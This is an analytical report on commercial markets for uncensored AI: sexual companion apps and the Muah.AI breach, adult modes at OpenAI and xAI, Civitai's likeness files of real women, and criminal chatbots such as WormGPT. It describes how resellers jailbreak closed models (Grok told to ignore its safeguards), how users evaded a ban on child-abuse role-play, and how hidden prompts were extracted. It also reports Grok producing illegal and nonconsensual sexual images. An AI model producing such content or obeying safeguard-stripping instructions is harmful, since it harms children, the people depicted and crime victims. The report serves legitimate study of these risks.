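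Of the 52 applications, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 offered uncensored chat, 10 helped with hacking or malicious code, and eight wrote sexual stories. Some did more than one. Two of the seven directories list only sexual chatbots, which must have raised the count for sexual role-play.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* classes 43 of the 52 as offering "malicious services". But only 10 offered hacking or malicious code, so at least 33 are classed that way only for sexual content, much of which may be lawful fiction for adults.

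Eighteen of the 52 applications used MythoMax-L2-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model suited to role-play and stories, and six used a Dolphin model. Thirty-seven offered ordinary open models or closed ones such as GPT-4o alongside uncensored ones.

Many operators ignored the models' licenses. The 52 applications used 98 uncensored open models, and 25 of those models (25.5%) had licenses that restricted commercial use. Almost half the applications used at least one of the 25. A pseudonymous volunteer who made one of these models is unlikely to sue and may never find out, because an operator can show customers a different name for the model.

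### What Muah.AI sells

Muah.AI presented two compressed Dolphin models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, as "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". The researchers identified them from discussions on the company's Discord server. A customer who knew the real names could have run either model on a decent laptop for free.

The product includes much more than the model. Customers can chat, exchange and generate pictures, and have voice conversations with a virtual girlfriend or boyfriend, according to *Muah.AI*, a page by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Membership came in three tiers, from $19.99 to $99.99 a month, and the higher tiers gave access to more powerful models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1.

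Muah.AI's revenue is hard to estimate. It had more than 14,000 active users on Discord, and the researchers found 183 accounts that had mentioned paying since September 2023. At the lowest price, the company would earn about $3,700 a month if only those 183 paid, all at the same time, and about $280,000 if all 14,000 did. Even this range may be wrong, because many customers of a sexual chatbot probably never join a public discussion of it.

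### How these services earn and why they use open weights

Of the 52 applications, 19 charged a subscription, 18 sold credits that customers spent on each request, and 15 were free. Subscriptions bring in steady income, but a few heavy users can cost the operator more than they pay. Credits avoid that problem, though customers may dislike seeing their balance fall during an intimate conversation.

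Operators charged for 59% of the uncensored models they offered, 64% of the ordinary open ones and 87% of the closed ones, so they did not generally charge extra for the lack of refusals. This pattern fits their costs better than a premium on explicit content, because closed models usually cost them more. Muah.AI also charged more for tiers with stronger models. Venice.ai is a partial exception, since it charges two and a half times as much per input token for its uncensored role-play model as for its general uncensored one.

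A rough calculation shows why cheap models matter so much. Suppose a customer sends 100 messages a day. With each one, the application sends the model 4,000 tokens of character description and earlier conversation, and the model writes 200 tokens back. Over 30 days that makes 12 million input tokens and 600,000 output tokens. At Venice.ai's prices for its general uncensored model, the text would cost the operator:

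12 × $0.20 + 0.6 × $0.90 = $2.94 a month

A $19.99 subscription would cover that easily, leaving money for pictures, voice calls and advertising. The input alone would cost $75 with GPT-5.5, at Venice.ai's price of $6.25 per million input tokens. Storing repeated input would reduce both bills, but the gap would remain large.

Some mainstream models are cheaper than the uncensored ones, so operators must have reasons besides cost for choosing uncensored models. If an operator's whole business is sexual chat, a closed provider can refuse its explicit requests or close its account. An operator with its own copy of an open model avoids both risks and can train the model further to play its characters better, as the storytelling service DreamGen did. It still depends on payment companies, whose rules on sexual content have also put pressure on the model hub Civitai.

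Free software has not replaced these services. 10a Labs found that the 92 sexual role-play and storytelling projects on GitHub averaged only 3.7 stars, and the most popular had 81.

### The 2024 data breach

In September 2024 a hacker stole Muah.AI's database, which contained 1.9 million email addresses and the prompts users had written to generate images. Many prompts described the sexual exploitation of children, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Muah.AI Data Breach* (2024), a record on a site where people can check whether a breach exposed their data.

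The hacker took the data to the technology news site 404 Media, whose *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that many users had also tried to create chatbots that would act out child sexual abuse. The hacker described the website as "a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together" and said that finding weaknesses in it had been fairly quick.

The stolen prompts show what users asked for, but not what the service produced. Kotaku Australia's *AI Companion Site Hacked, Data Reveals Users Trying To Simulate Child Abuse* describes users as trying to simulate child abuse and "possibly succeeding". The published accounts do not give the share of users who made such requests. Requests for images went to an image generator separate from the Dolphin models that wrote the text.

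Muah.AI banned role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse and had begun to remove them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that some users got around the ban by calling a character an adult while implying that it was a child. In *Weekly Update 421*, Troy Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, describes a backlash from Muah.AI's users, who thought that attempts to stop sexual images of young children went too far. He also met people who defended the requests by saying that no "actual" abuse had taken place.

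The breach also harmed customers with lawful tastes. Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024) points out that Muah.AI had promised "absolute privacy" and encrypted communication. Yet the database linked sexual fantasies to email addresses, many of which seemed to contain real names. Encrypting messages in transit does not protect them if the server stores them in readable form.

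Venice.ai and Abliteration.ai promise not to store prompts. If Muah.AI had stored none, its customers would have been safer, but outsiders would have learned much less about the requests involving children.

### Where lawful fiction ends

Sexually explicit stories about fictional adults, written for adults, are legal in most Western countries. Using a computer to generate sexual images of children does not make them lawful. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images and gets them removed, treats AI-generated ones as criminal material. Countries differ more on purely written sexual stories about minors. Making sexual images of real adults without their consent is a separate wrong, with an identifiable victim.

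At least one other role-play service had this problem. According to the IWF's *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse*, its analysts acted on 17 reports of AI-generated abuse images between 1 June and 7 August 2025, all from a single site that let users simulate sexual scenarios with child characters. The images' metadata showed that someone had deliberately requested them, so a badly trained model had not produced them by accident.

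### Adult modes at the large companies

OpenAI came close to competing for the lawful part of this market. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, citing the principle "treat adult users like adults". The company delayed the feature twice and shelved it in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that staff, investors and advisors objected, and that some investors saw a "relatively small upside" compared with the damage to the company's reputation.

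OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When the engineers used training data that included sexual content, the models also described incest and bestiality, which the engineers struggled to filter out.

OpenAI also planned to estimate users' ages instead of checking their identity. In tests, the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so at that error rate it would let through about 12 million of them. As of September 2026, Adult Mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

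Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok animated companions that flirt and undress, and a "spicy" mode for video. The news site Storyboard18 reported in January 2026 that downloads and spending in the app had risen sharply afterwards. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that in long conversations even companions built for teenagers began to answer teen accounts with explicit content. Axios reports that Grok also generated illegal sexual images of children, and that even after a safety update, users could still make sexual images of people who had not consented.

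In June 2026, xAI's terms still said that Grok might generate "sexual situations", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Grok has therefore taken some of the demand, but nobody has published figures on how many of its users would otherwise have paid for a service like Muah.AI. On OpenRouter, closed models' share of role-play fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by that November, so mainstream companies were losing share there even before OpenAI gave up its plan.

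### Three policies on lawful adult fiction

Large companies could allow erotica for adults. Venice.ai's argument for letting adults choose is strongest here, because a story about invented adults has no victim. A practical argument is that customers whom ChatGPT turns away can go to smaller companies with less money for security and moderation, where they risk being harmed by breaches like Muah.AI's.

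The main arguments for refusing sexual chat concern children and emotional dependence. A general chatbot has many young users, and Grok's record suggests that explicit features can reach them. OpenAI's advisers warned that sexual chat could create unhealthy attachments and seriously affect mental health. There is little long-term evidence on this, and OpenAI said it wanted to study the question before deciding. One company's refusal keeps explicit chat out of a product that children use for homework, though it won't stop determined adults from finding it elsewhere.

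A third policy would leave erotica to specialist services that check customers' ages and ban sexual content about minors. Tracey Follows, a futurist interviewed by Axios, expects specialists to fill the gap with something like OnlyFans, the subscription site for adult content. This policy would separate adult material from general chatbots more cleanly than an adult mode does. But Muah.AI had a stated age limit of 18, and stating a limit doesn't verify anyone's age. Verifying age could require identity documents, which would make a breach even more damaging unless an outside company confirmed the customer's age without passing on a name.

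A specialist service also doesn't need a model that will help with malware or bombs. A developer could try to remove only the refusals about sex, as Perplexity did with political censorship. OpenAI's difficulties suggest that this would be harder for sex than for politics, so a careful operator would also need filters that check requests and pictures for sexual content involving children. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool and guidance for developers in November 2026. These make it easier for willing operators to block such material, but they don't affect operators who would rather not check for it.

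## Civitai: a model hub under pressure from payment companies

Civitai is the busiest hub for open-weight models that make images. By the end of 2024 it offered more than 34,000 free add-on files that each reproduce a real person's appearance, usually a woman's. Journalists had criticized the site for this since 2023, but Civitai banned the files only in May 2025, when it was losing the ability to take card payments. By then many users had copies, and some soon posted them elsewhere.

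### Why image models came first

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, in 2022, and Civitai opened that November. Eric Hartford published his case for uncensored text models six months later.

An image model like Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it in steps until it has a picture that fits the user's text. It can't refuse a request in words, and it generally has no refusal training to undo. Its developer instead relies on filters that check the request or the picture, and on keeping some images out of the training data. As with text models, people who run the model on their own computers can do so without the filters.

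Teaching a model to draw something new takes further training, which became cheap with a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the model's own weights alone and trains a small set of extra numbers to add to them. Suppose one layer's weights form a grid, W, of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. LoRA builds the change to that grid by multiplying two thin grids, B (1,000 by 8) and A (8 by 1,000):

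adapted weights = W + B × A

Training then sets only 16,000 numbers instead of a million. This produces a small add-on file that people load with a full model.

Many add-ons imitate an art style or a cartoon character, while others teach a model to draw sexual content or one person's likeness. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a University of Oxford study, found that some creators had used as few as 20 photos of a person, and that one tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Such photos are often on Instagram, whereas the text needed to restore a filtered model's knowledge of biology is hard to get.

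The trade in these add-ons works much like the trade in safety-stripped models. Volunteers alter a free model so that it produces what its developer tried to prevent, and a company earns money by running the altered model. The add-ons are not strictly safety-stripped models, because they add an ability rather than removing refusals.

### How Civitai makes money

Anyone can download most of Civitai's files for free. The company charges people to make images on its machines instead of their own. They pay in Buzz, an internal currency that costs $1 per 1,000, or buy a membership.

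Some of this money goes to creators, who earn Buzz when other people generate images with their models and can exchange it for cash. The payout pool depends on the previous month's revenue, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), so creators also lose income when the company can't take payments.

Users can also tip creators, but tips gave little incentive to make likeness files. Hawkins and colleagues put total tips for these files at about $1,500, or roughly four cents per file. Status may have been a stronger incentive. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, describe a "celebrity-creator leaderboard" on the site and argue that its rewards favor sensational material.

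By November 2024 Civitai had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Civitai had raised over $5 million from investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, which also paid for Dolphin's computing.

In 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, one user estimates that 90% of the site's content was sexual, while Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, argues that less than 20% was rated PG-13 or above. Maier's figure looks too low. Wagner and Cetinic collected 40 million images with Civitai's own ratings and found that the share not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. They seem to count everything rated above PG as not safe for work, including pictures of people in revealing clothes, so the share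 that was pornography may have been much lower.

Every training picture needs a caption, and some of the sexual content comes from the programs most creators use to write them. The most popular of these programs take their vocabulary from Danbooru, an anime image board with many sexual tags. Wagner and Cetinic found at least one sexual tag in about half of the widely downloaded files whose captions they could read. They also prompted the ten most popular full models with only the word "woman" and then only the word "man". The models mostly drew naked women and often drew men in professional clothes.

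### Who the likeness files depict

Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai for models tagged "Celebrity" by their uploaders. They found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads, an average of about 430 each. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when a better open image model called Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 that December. One account had uploaded 975 of the models, and half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

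Of the 100 most downloaded files, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Film and television actors were the largest category, with 46, followed by musicians with 25, adult performers with 14 and internet personalities with 13. Not everyone with a "Celebrity" file was famous, and one person had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers read the names and descriptions of 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of these versions depicted a real person, and 96% of those people were women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these versions and Hugging Face hosted 197. None of the descriptions they examined mentioned the person's consent.

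For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, so they measured the supply of files, not how people used them. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" files "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". These tags probably understate how often the files were meant for sexual images, because Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages but allowed likeness files with innocent sample pictures. A user could download such a file and make explicit images at home, where Civitai could not see them.

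Wagner and Cetinic used a different label, Civitai's own flag for real people, and counted 33,804 likeness files. This is close to the Oxford count, so the number is probably about right for the end of 2024. Civitai later deleted at least 50,000 such files. Five more months of uploads at December's rate would have brought the Oxford total to about 46,000, so growth explains most of the difference.

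Wagner and Cetinic also used three language models to identify the people from the files' names and tags, and kept only the answers on which the models largely agreed. The resulting list has 8,243 people, most often from the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. A language model can recognize only people with a public record, so the list leaves out private individuals.

### What people paid for custom models

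In late 2023 Civitai introduced bounties, which let a user offer Buzz for a custom model or image and choose a winner from the entries. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reports that at least one early bounty was for a model of a private person with no significant online presence.

Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA file, which the person who posted the bounty can reuse to make any number of images. Requests for explicit content made up 48% of all the bounties, and by September 2024 they made up more than half of each week's bounties.

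The researchers used GPT-4.1 to find requests involving real people, and one person checked the results. They confirmed 323 requests, just under 7% of all bounties, and 289 of these targeted women. Only 24 were openly explicit, but an innocent request can produce a file that someone later uses to make explicit images.

Bounties paid an average of $6.00 for explicit work and $5.30 for everything else. They totaled about $27,300 over 15 months, though some requesters paid extra through unofficial channels. Few creators can have made a living this way, and the sums were too small to matter much to Civitai. The low price was bad for the people depicted, because a stranger could order a custom model of them for a few dollars.

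Civitai banned bounties for likenesses of real people in August 2024 but enforced the rule poorly, and Ghosh and colleagues still found such requests when they wrote their study. A notice limiting the use of real people's likenesses to work-safe, non-commercial images appeared on 86% of the non-explicit requests for real people but only 58% of the explicit ones. When other users questioned the ethics of one request, its poster replied that the pictures showed their wife. Nobody could check this, and the woman had no way to confirm or deny it.

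### How Civitai lost its card payments

To accept cards, a website needs a payment processor, a company that passes the charge to the customer's bank and the money to the seller. Stripe, one of the largest, used to process Civitai's payments despite its policy of refusing adult businesses, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*. Civitai moved to another provider, Paddle, in August 2024.

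Civitai (2025) wrote in October 2025 that payment processors had told it in January to remove all sexual content or lose card payments, and that better moderation would not be enough.

Civitai first tried to satisfy payment companies with narrower rules. In April it banned content depicting incest, self-harm and some fetishes, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. It also stopped creators from earning money with likenesses of real people and made those likenesses harder to find. Its card processor decided to leave anyway. On 20 May Civitai warned users that card payments would end on the 23rd, but the processor withdrew on the 22nd.

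That same day, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image of a real person, however innocent. The ban covered fan art of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford. The company said specialist payment firms needed to see the change finished within the week to continue talks.

Civitai also mentioned the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week, but the payment firms' deadline explains the ban's breadth and timing. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It doesn't prohibit likeness files, so it can't explain a ban that covers non-sexual pictures of Indiana Jones.

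Even this did not quickly restore card payments. Civitai offered gift cards and cryptocurrency as alternatives, but the number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Many customers were evidently unwilling to switch payment methods.

In July, Stability AI banned the use of its models for sexually explicit content. In *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), Civitai told users that it would remove Stability's core models from its image generator. A developer's terms can therefore also change what a hosting company offers even after the weights are public, but they are much harder to enforce against someone running a copy at home.

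### Where the banned files went

Users had begun organizing an archive earlier in May, when Civitai first hinted at new rules. Hundreds gathered on a Discord server and re-uploaded files to Hugging Face, some using software that uploaded them in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how a reporter traced more than 5,000 of these files. Wagner and Cetinic had supplied a list of deleted files with their digital fingerprints, and the reporter looked these up on a website the archivists had built.

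The copies had names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. People had to know about the archivists' website, which linked the old names to the new addresses.

The 5,000 copies were about a tenth of the files Civitai deleted. The true share was probably higher, because members were still uploading and the reporter could find only what the archive listed. Other people kept files on their own computers or shared them privately. Still, the ban ended easy searching and on-site generation at the largest source, and made it harder to earn money or status from new likeness files. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual AI pornography, at least for a time.

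Many creators moved to Tensor.Art, a rival hub, according to 404 Media (2025). In July Tensor.Art also "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, again under pressure from payment processors. Processors could pressure commercial hubs in this way, but not volunteers who gave the files away.

### Two sites with the same files

In October 2025 Civitai expanded Civitai Green, a version of the site without sexual content, and gave it its own currency, "Green Buzz", which customers could buy by card through Stripe. Sexual images on the main site required "Yellow Buzz", which customers could not buy by card.

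In April 2026 the company further separated mature content from the rest by moving it to a new address, civitai.red, where customers could pay only in cryptocurrency, according to *Civitai alternative*, a page by its competitor Sogni. The company's weekly updates in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) show that both sites were still running in November 2026. A creator can now give a model a different title, description and cover picture on each site. Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content, but the files and download counts are the same on both.

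Civitai has also expanded paid requests. Since November 2026, customers have been able to hire an approved creator to make a LoRA, and Civitai holds the Buzz until the customer accepts the work. A month earlier, Civitai stopped checking users' captions for training images and now checks only the trigger word, which activates the finished LoRA. This could make it easier to train a LoRA on a real person's likeness unnoticed.

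Payment companies could put the same pressure on Venice.ai, since few of its users pay in cryptocurrency. Heretic and the free models people make with it have no sales for these companies to interrupt.

### The creators' objection

Civitai and many of its creators see payment companies as unaccountable censors. The company complains that processors label it high-risk for allowing mature content "even when it's legal and moderated". It now wants to let thousands of communities run their own versions of the site, so that no processor or government could shut them all down.

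The complaint has merit. The January ultimatum covered all sexual content, including drawings of fictional adults that harm nobody. A processor doesn't have to publish its reasons, hear an appeal or apply its rules consistently, and Stripe's record with Civitai suggests it did not. A few companies handle most online payments, so a creator they all reject can't simply choose another.

The objection is much weaker for likeness files. The people depicted had less say than the creators did, and many probably never knew that a file existed. They could ask Civitai to remove a file, but they had to find it first. Civitai had also had more than a year to act on press reports, and bounties for real people had continued despite its ban.

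Laws can be more precise than a payment processor's rules, and people can challenge them in court, but they can also be slow or lead a company to leave a market. Civitai blocked visitors from the United Kingdom in 2025, saying its team was too small to comply with the country's Online Safety Act.

Requiring consent would address the likeness files without restricting lawful erotica. Civitai said in May 2025 that it was working on ways to verify consent and might then allow likeness files again. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hubs demand evidence of consent and ban the few people who upload the most, both of which Civitai could have done before any payment company intervened.

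## WormGPT and its successors: criminal resale

WormGPT, the first widely known chatbot sold for crime, went on sale in June 2023 and shut down two months later. Many imitators followed, some under the same name. When researchers identified the model behind a service, it was usually a mainstream closed one, such as GPT-3.5 or Grok. Other sellers took the money and delivered nothing. Criminals can also run safety-stripped models on their own machines, but outsiders see very little of that.

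### The original WormGPT

According to Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, WormGPT's creator began work on it in February 2023 and released it that June on Hack Forums, a popular hacking forum. Subscriptions cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private setup cost about €5,000.

WormGPT ran on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI published in 2021. GPT-J is a base model, so it had no trained refusals to remove. In a forum thread described by SOCRadar, the developer told a potential buyer that the training data focused on malware. The data was secret, so buyers could not verify this.

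Krebs on Security (2023) identified the seller of WormGPT as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. In an interview, Morais said that roughly 200 customers had paid for WormGPT and admitted that it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI" apart from its large dataset.

He also said the service had started blocking some subjects, including murder, kidnapping, financial crime and ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until they pay). But he was still telling forum users that WormGPT would write malware most antivirus programs would miss.

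WormGPT shut down on 8 August 2023, the day the interview appeared, and its developers blamed the media attention. The coverage had also made the name famous, which helped the people who later reused it.

### The first systematic study

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied 212 malicious AI applications from 2023, but only 14 were commercial services advertised on underground markets. The other 198 were on Poe and FlowGPT, public sites where anyone can build a chatbot on top of an existing model. The researchers counted one of these chatbots as malicious if it gave a usable harmful answer at least once in three tries.

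The 14 services appeared in 25 listings, and one seller had posted 11 of those listings. The number of listings rose from two to 12 during July and August 2023, while WormGPT was in the news. Prices ranged from $0.78 for 50 messages to $199 a month, and eight of the services charged a monthly subscription.

Lin and colleagues could trace revenue only for WormGPT. They found one Bitcoin address and one Ethereum address that together received $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September. If 200 customers paid that sum, each would have spent about $140 on average. Morais said other programmers had done most of the work, so he may have had to share the money.

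The payments are hard to match with the price list. The 27 Bitcoin payments averaged about $990, well above the price of a year's subscription, while the 57 Ethereum payments averaged $27, less than a month's. A few sales of the private setup could explain the high Bitcoin average but not the low Ethereum one.

The traced payments continued for five weeks after WormGPT announced its closure, and a WormGPT sales site was still online in June 2024. Some customers may have paid for a service that no longer existed, or someone else may have been using the name.

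The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT through the services' websites, which promised to email access automatically, but never received it. Forum users reported similar experiences with WormGPT and complained of scams involving FraudGPT and two other services. Customers who pay criminals in cryptocurrency are unlikely to get refunds.

Lin and colleagues obtained samples of nine services. Two, EscapeGPT and DarkGPT, were good at writing malicious code that ran and evaded virus scanners. Others wrote readable phishing emails, but most were poor at building fake websites. By March 2024, only four of the nine were still working.

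### Prices and customers since 2025

WormGPT has become a brand name that anyone can use. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a version called WormGPT 4, which went on sale around September 2025. It cost $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for lifetime access, and the seller also offered the source code.

WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. If all of them had bought lifetime access, the seller would have taken in about $126,000. The real figure is probably much lower, because joining the channel is free and some members may be researchers or journalists. By comparison, Venice.ai, a lawful business, reportedly takes in more than $70 million a year.

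A seller called xzin0vich launched an earlier WormGPT in October 2024. Its Telegram channel had about 7,500 members, but Simonovich does not report how many of them paid.

Prices have since fallen further. MessiahGPT cost $8 a month in August 2026, according to Antipov's *ChatGPT для плохих парней* (2026). That was less than half the price of Venice.ai's $18 plan. MessiahGPT's sellers promised help with ransomware, phishing and exploiting data breaches, according to Ticong's *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (2026).

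A month later, a service called Luciferus was for sale by subscription on a hacking forum. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that the security company Sophos found Luciferus could generate malware. Sophos warns in *Devil's advocate?* that such services make it easier for people without technical skills to get into cybercrime.

In Muncaster's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon describes a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web, which people reach with anonymizing software. More advertisements for these tools don't show that more people are buying them, though, and Halcyon has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells protection against such attacks.

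Some of these products are also bad value. In December 2026, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti described sellers who passed off ordinary models as special hacking AI (*В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов*, 2026). Experts it consulted said the models were safe and buyers were overpaying for them.

### How much of the trade uses stripped models

*Malla* labels five of the services it covers as using an "uncensored" model, but only FreedomGPT was traced to an uncensored open model, a version of Meta's Llama 2. The label is therefore weak evidence that stripped open models were already common in 2023. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT contained code that sent requests to older models on OpenAI's servers. DarkGPT claimed to use one of those models too, and EscapeGPT's network traffic pointed to GPT-3.5.

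WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT depended on OpenAI's older models and stopped working when OpenAI retired them in January 2024. A seller who had downloaded an open model would not have had this problem.

Later investigations found other closed models behind these products. Simonovich questioned two products sold as WormGPT about themselves and got them to reveal their hidden instructions. One was xAI's Grok, with instructions to ignore its safeguards. The other, xzin0vich's version, was Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Its seller had given it similar instructions and probably fine-tuned it too.

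Xanthorox's developer claimed to have built its models from scratch and to run them on private servers, according to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. But the Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox used several outside AI products, including Google's Gemini. Google disabled the accounts behind it.

Kriminal.ai operated on the open web rather than the dark web. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a site listed on Google search, with five price tiers and a polished cryptocurrency checkout. In August 2026, researchers at the security company ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok.

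| Service | Model behind it | Type of model |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | GPT-J | Open, never trained to refuse |
| BadGPT, XXXGPT, EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 | Closed |
| WolfGPT, Evil-GPT, DarkGPT | Older OpenAI models | Closed |
| FreedomGPT | Uncensored version of Llama 2 | Open, altered |
| WormGPT sold by xzin0vich (2024) | Mixtral | Open, probably altered |
| WormGPT sold by keanu (2025) | Grok | Closed |
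| Xanthorox | Gemini and other products | Closed, at least in part |
| Kriminal.ai | Grok | Closed |

Nine of these 12 services relied at least partly on closed models. Only two of the other three probably used an altered open model.

The 12 in the table are not a representative sample, because Google can search its own records for accounts that misuse Gemini, but nobody can do the same for an open model on a seller's private server. CyberScoop reports that products sold as WormGPT are usually "cobbled together from open-source models". Open models may therefore be more common in the market than in the table, although many sellers clearly don't use them.

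Closed models appeal to sellers because they are generally more capable than open ones and don't require the seller to have expensive machines. The seller may not have to pay for the AI service either. Google describes a black market in stolen API keys, which let software use a paid AI service and charge the key's owner.

Criminals can also buy access to commercial chatbots directly. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum sellers offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. These sellers compete with anyone selling criminals a safety-stripped open-weight model.

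### Forum users who give the method away

Sellers of criminal chatbots also compete with free advice. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, researchers searched three hacking forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings, which mentioned 61 models. Twenty of the listings promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users taught beginners to build their own substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT. One shared a script for a free chatbot called DarkGPT.

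The search could miss sellers who hide which model they use, so 32 is probably too low. Some of the promoted applications were ordinary public websites for role-play or security work. Even so, the free guides show why it is hard for sellers to keep prices up. A buyer who learns that the product is a free model with a few instructions added has little reason to pay every month.

In 2023, a reader commenting on the Krebs on Security interview asked how WormGPT could have any customers when free uncensored models were so easy to find. One answer is that many criminals have limited technical skills. Sophos found forum users asking one another for help with basic setup, and recruiters looking for people who could write effective prompts for them. Someone who can't install a model might find an $8 subscription worthwhile, as long as the service works.

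Unit 42 found that these tools are also becoming easier to install. Its researchers were often able to set up KawaiiGPT, a free tool first seen in July 2025, in less than five minutes. The developer claimed that KawaiiGPT had more than 500 registered users, with several hundred active each week, and that it was a custom model. Unit 42 did not establish whether the model was custom.

### What harm investigators have found

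Most of the named incidents involve closed models. Sophos describes a forum administrator's post about an attacker who used Claude to break into Mexican government networks and steal data, then tried to get more information from ChatGPT. The Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that APT42, an Iranian hacking group, used Gemini to develop malicious tools. It also found malware called HONESTCUE that used Gemini to write part of its code while running.

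Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported in November 2025 that attackers were using AI-enabled malware in real operations. But three months later, the group wrote that criminals had not yet made breakthroughs in developing AI tools. Sophos similarly found that only a limited number of criminals used generative AI for deception, and it had not confirmed many of the claims on forums.

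Criminals have often doubted the value of such tools. Sophos found this skepticism among many forum users soon after WormGPT closed. By 2026, some criminals were worried that AI would take paid work away from people who write malware.

The evidence about stripped models is thinner. The NPR report that WYSU republished does not identify the "uncensored" AI behind the pro-ISIS user's claim about Trump Tower or show whether the AI's answer was correct. There is also no sign that the person went further. "Uncensored" could also refer to a resold closed model, as it did with Kriminal.ai.

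In its fraud example, NPR names a stripping tool, Heretic, but does not say whether the would-be scam caller used it or defrauded anyone. NPR also found several accounts on X that claimed to have made pornography with abliterated models. These examples show that some people with bad intentions know about stripped models and want to use them, but they do not show how much damage has resulted.

*DIG AI* (Underhill, 2026) links an uncensored dark-web service identified in 2025 to both cybercrime and extremism. Investigators can examine such a service, but they have much less evidence to work with when an extremist downloads a model and uses it alone.

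10a Labs counted malicious applications on GitHub but did not check whether anyone had used them in a crime.

### The value of privacy to criminals

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that open models matter to attackers mainly because nobody monitors how they are used. He points out that an attacker who uses a closed model leaves a record of targets, methods and goals on the developer's servers. Even if the model answers every question, investigators may later read the whole plan.

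Saxe thinks GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in 2026, changed this because it could carry out long hacking tasks almost as well as the best closed models. He also thinks that removing its refusals would be trivial, and that an attacker could then run it privately on eight high-end GPUs, rented for roughly $16 an hour.

This argument fits what is known about how developers catch criminals. Xanthorox had advertised privacy, but it sent some of its customers' requests through Gemini, so Google, which has a team that looks for hackers, could shut down its accounts.

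Buyers who need secrecy have good reason to avoid resellers. They can't easily check which model a service uses or whether the seller keeps their prompts, and the seller may be a thief or an undercover investigator. Running a free stripped model themselves would be safer. If the most capable criminals reason this way, the paid services will mostly attract beginners, and researchers who study those services will learn little about the more dangerous users.

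Saxe also expects a "dark economy" of sellers who host powerful open models for other criminals. Buyers would no longer need their own hardware, but they would again have to trust a seller. At least one seller in 2026, Kriminal.ai, still preferred to resell a closed model, Grok.

The main reason to doubt that stripped models give criminals a large advantage is that investigators have traced few serious attacks to them, and the attacks linked to the later GLM-5.3 are disputed. Thousands of these models have been freely available for years, so if the advantage were large, some evidence should have turned up by now in arrests, leaked chats or seized computers.

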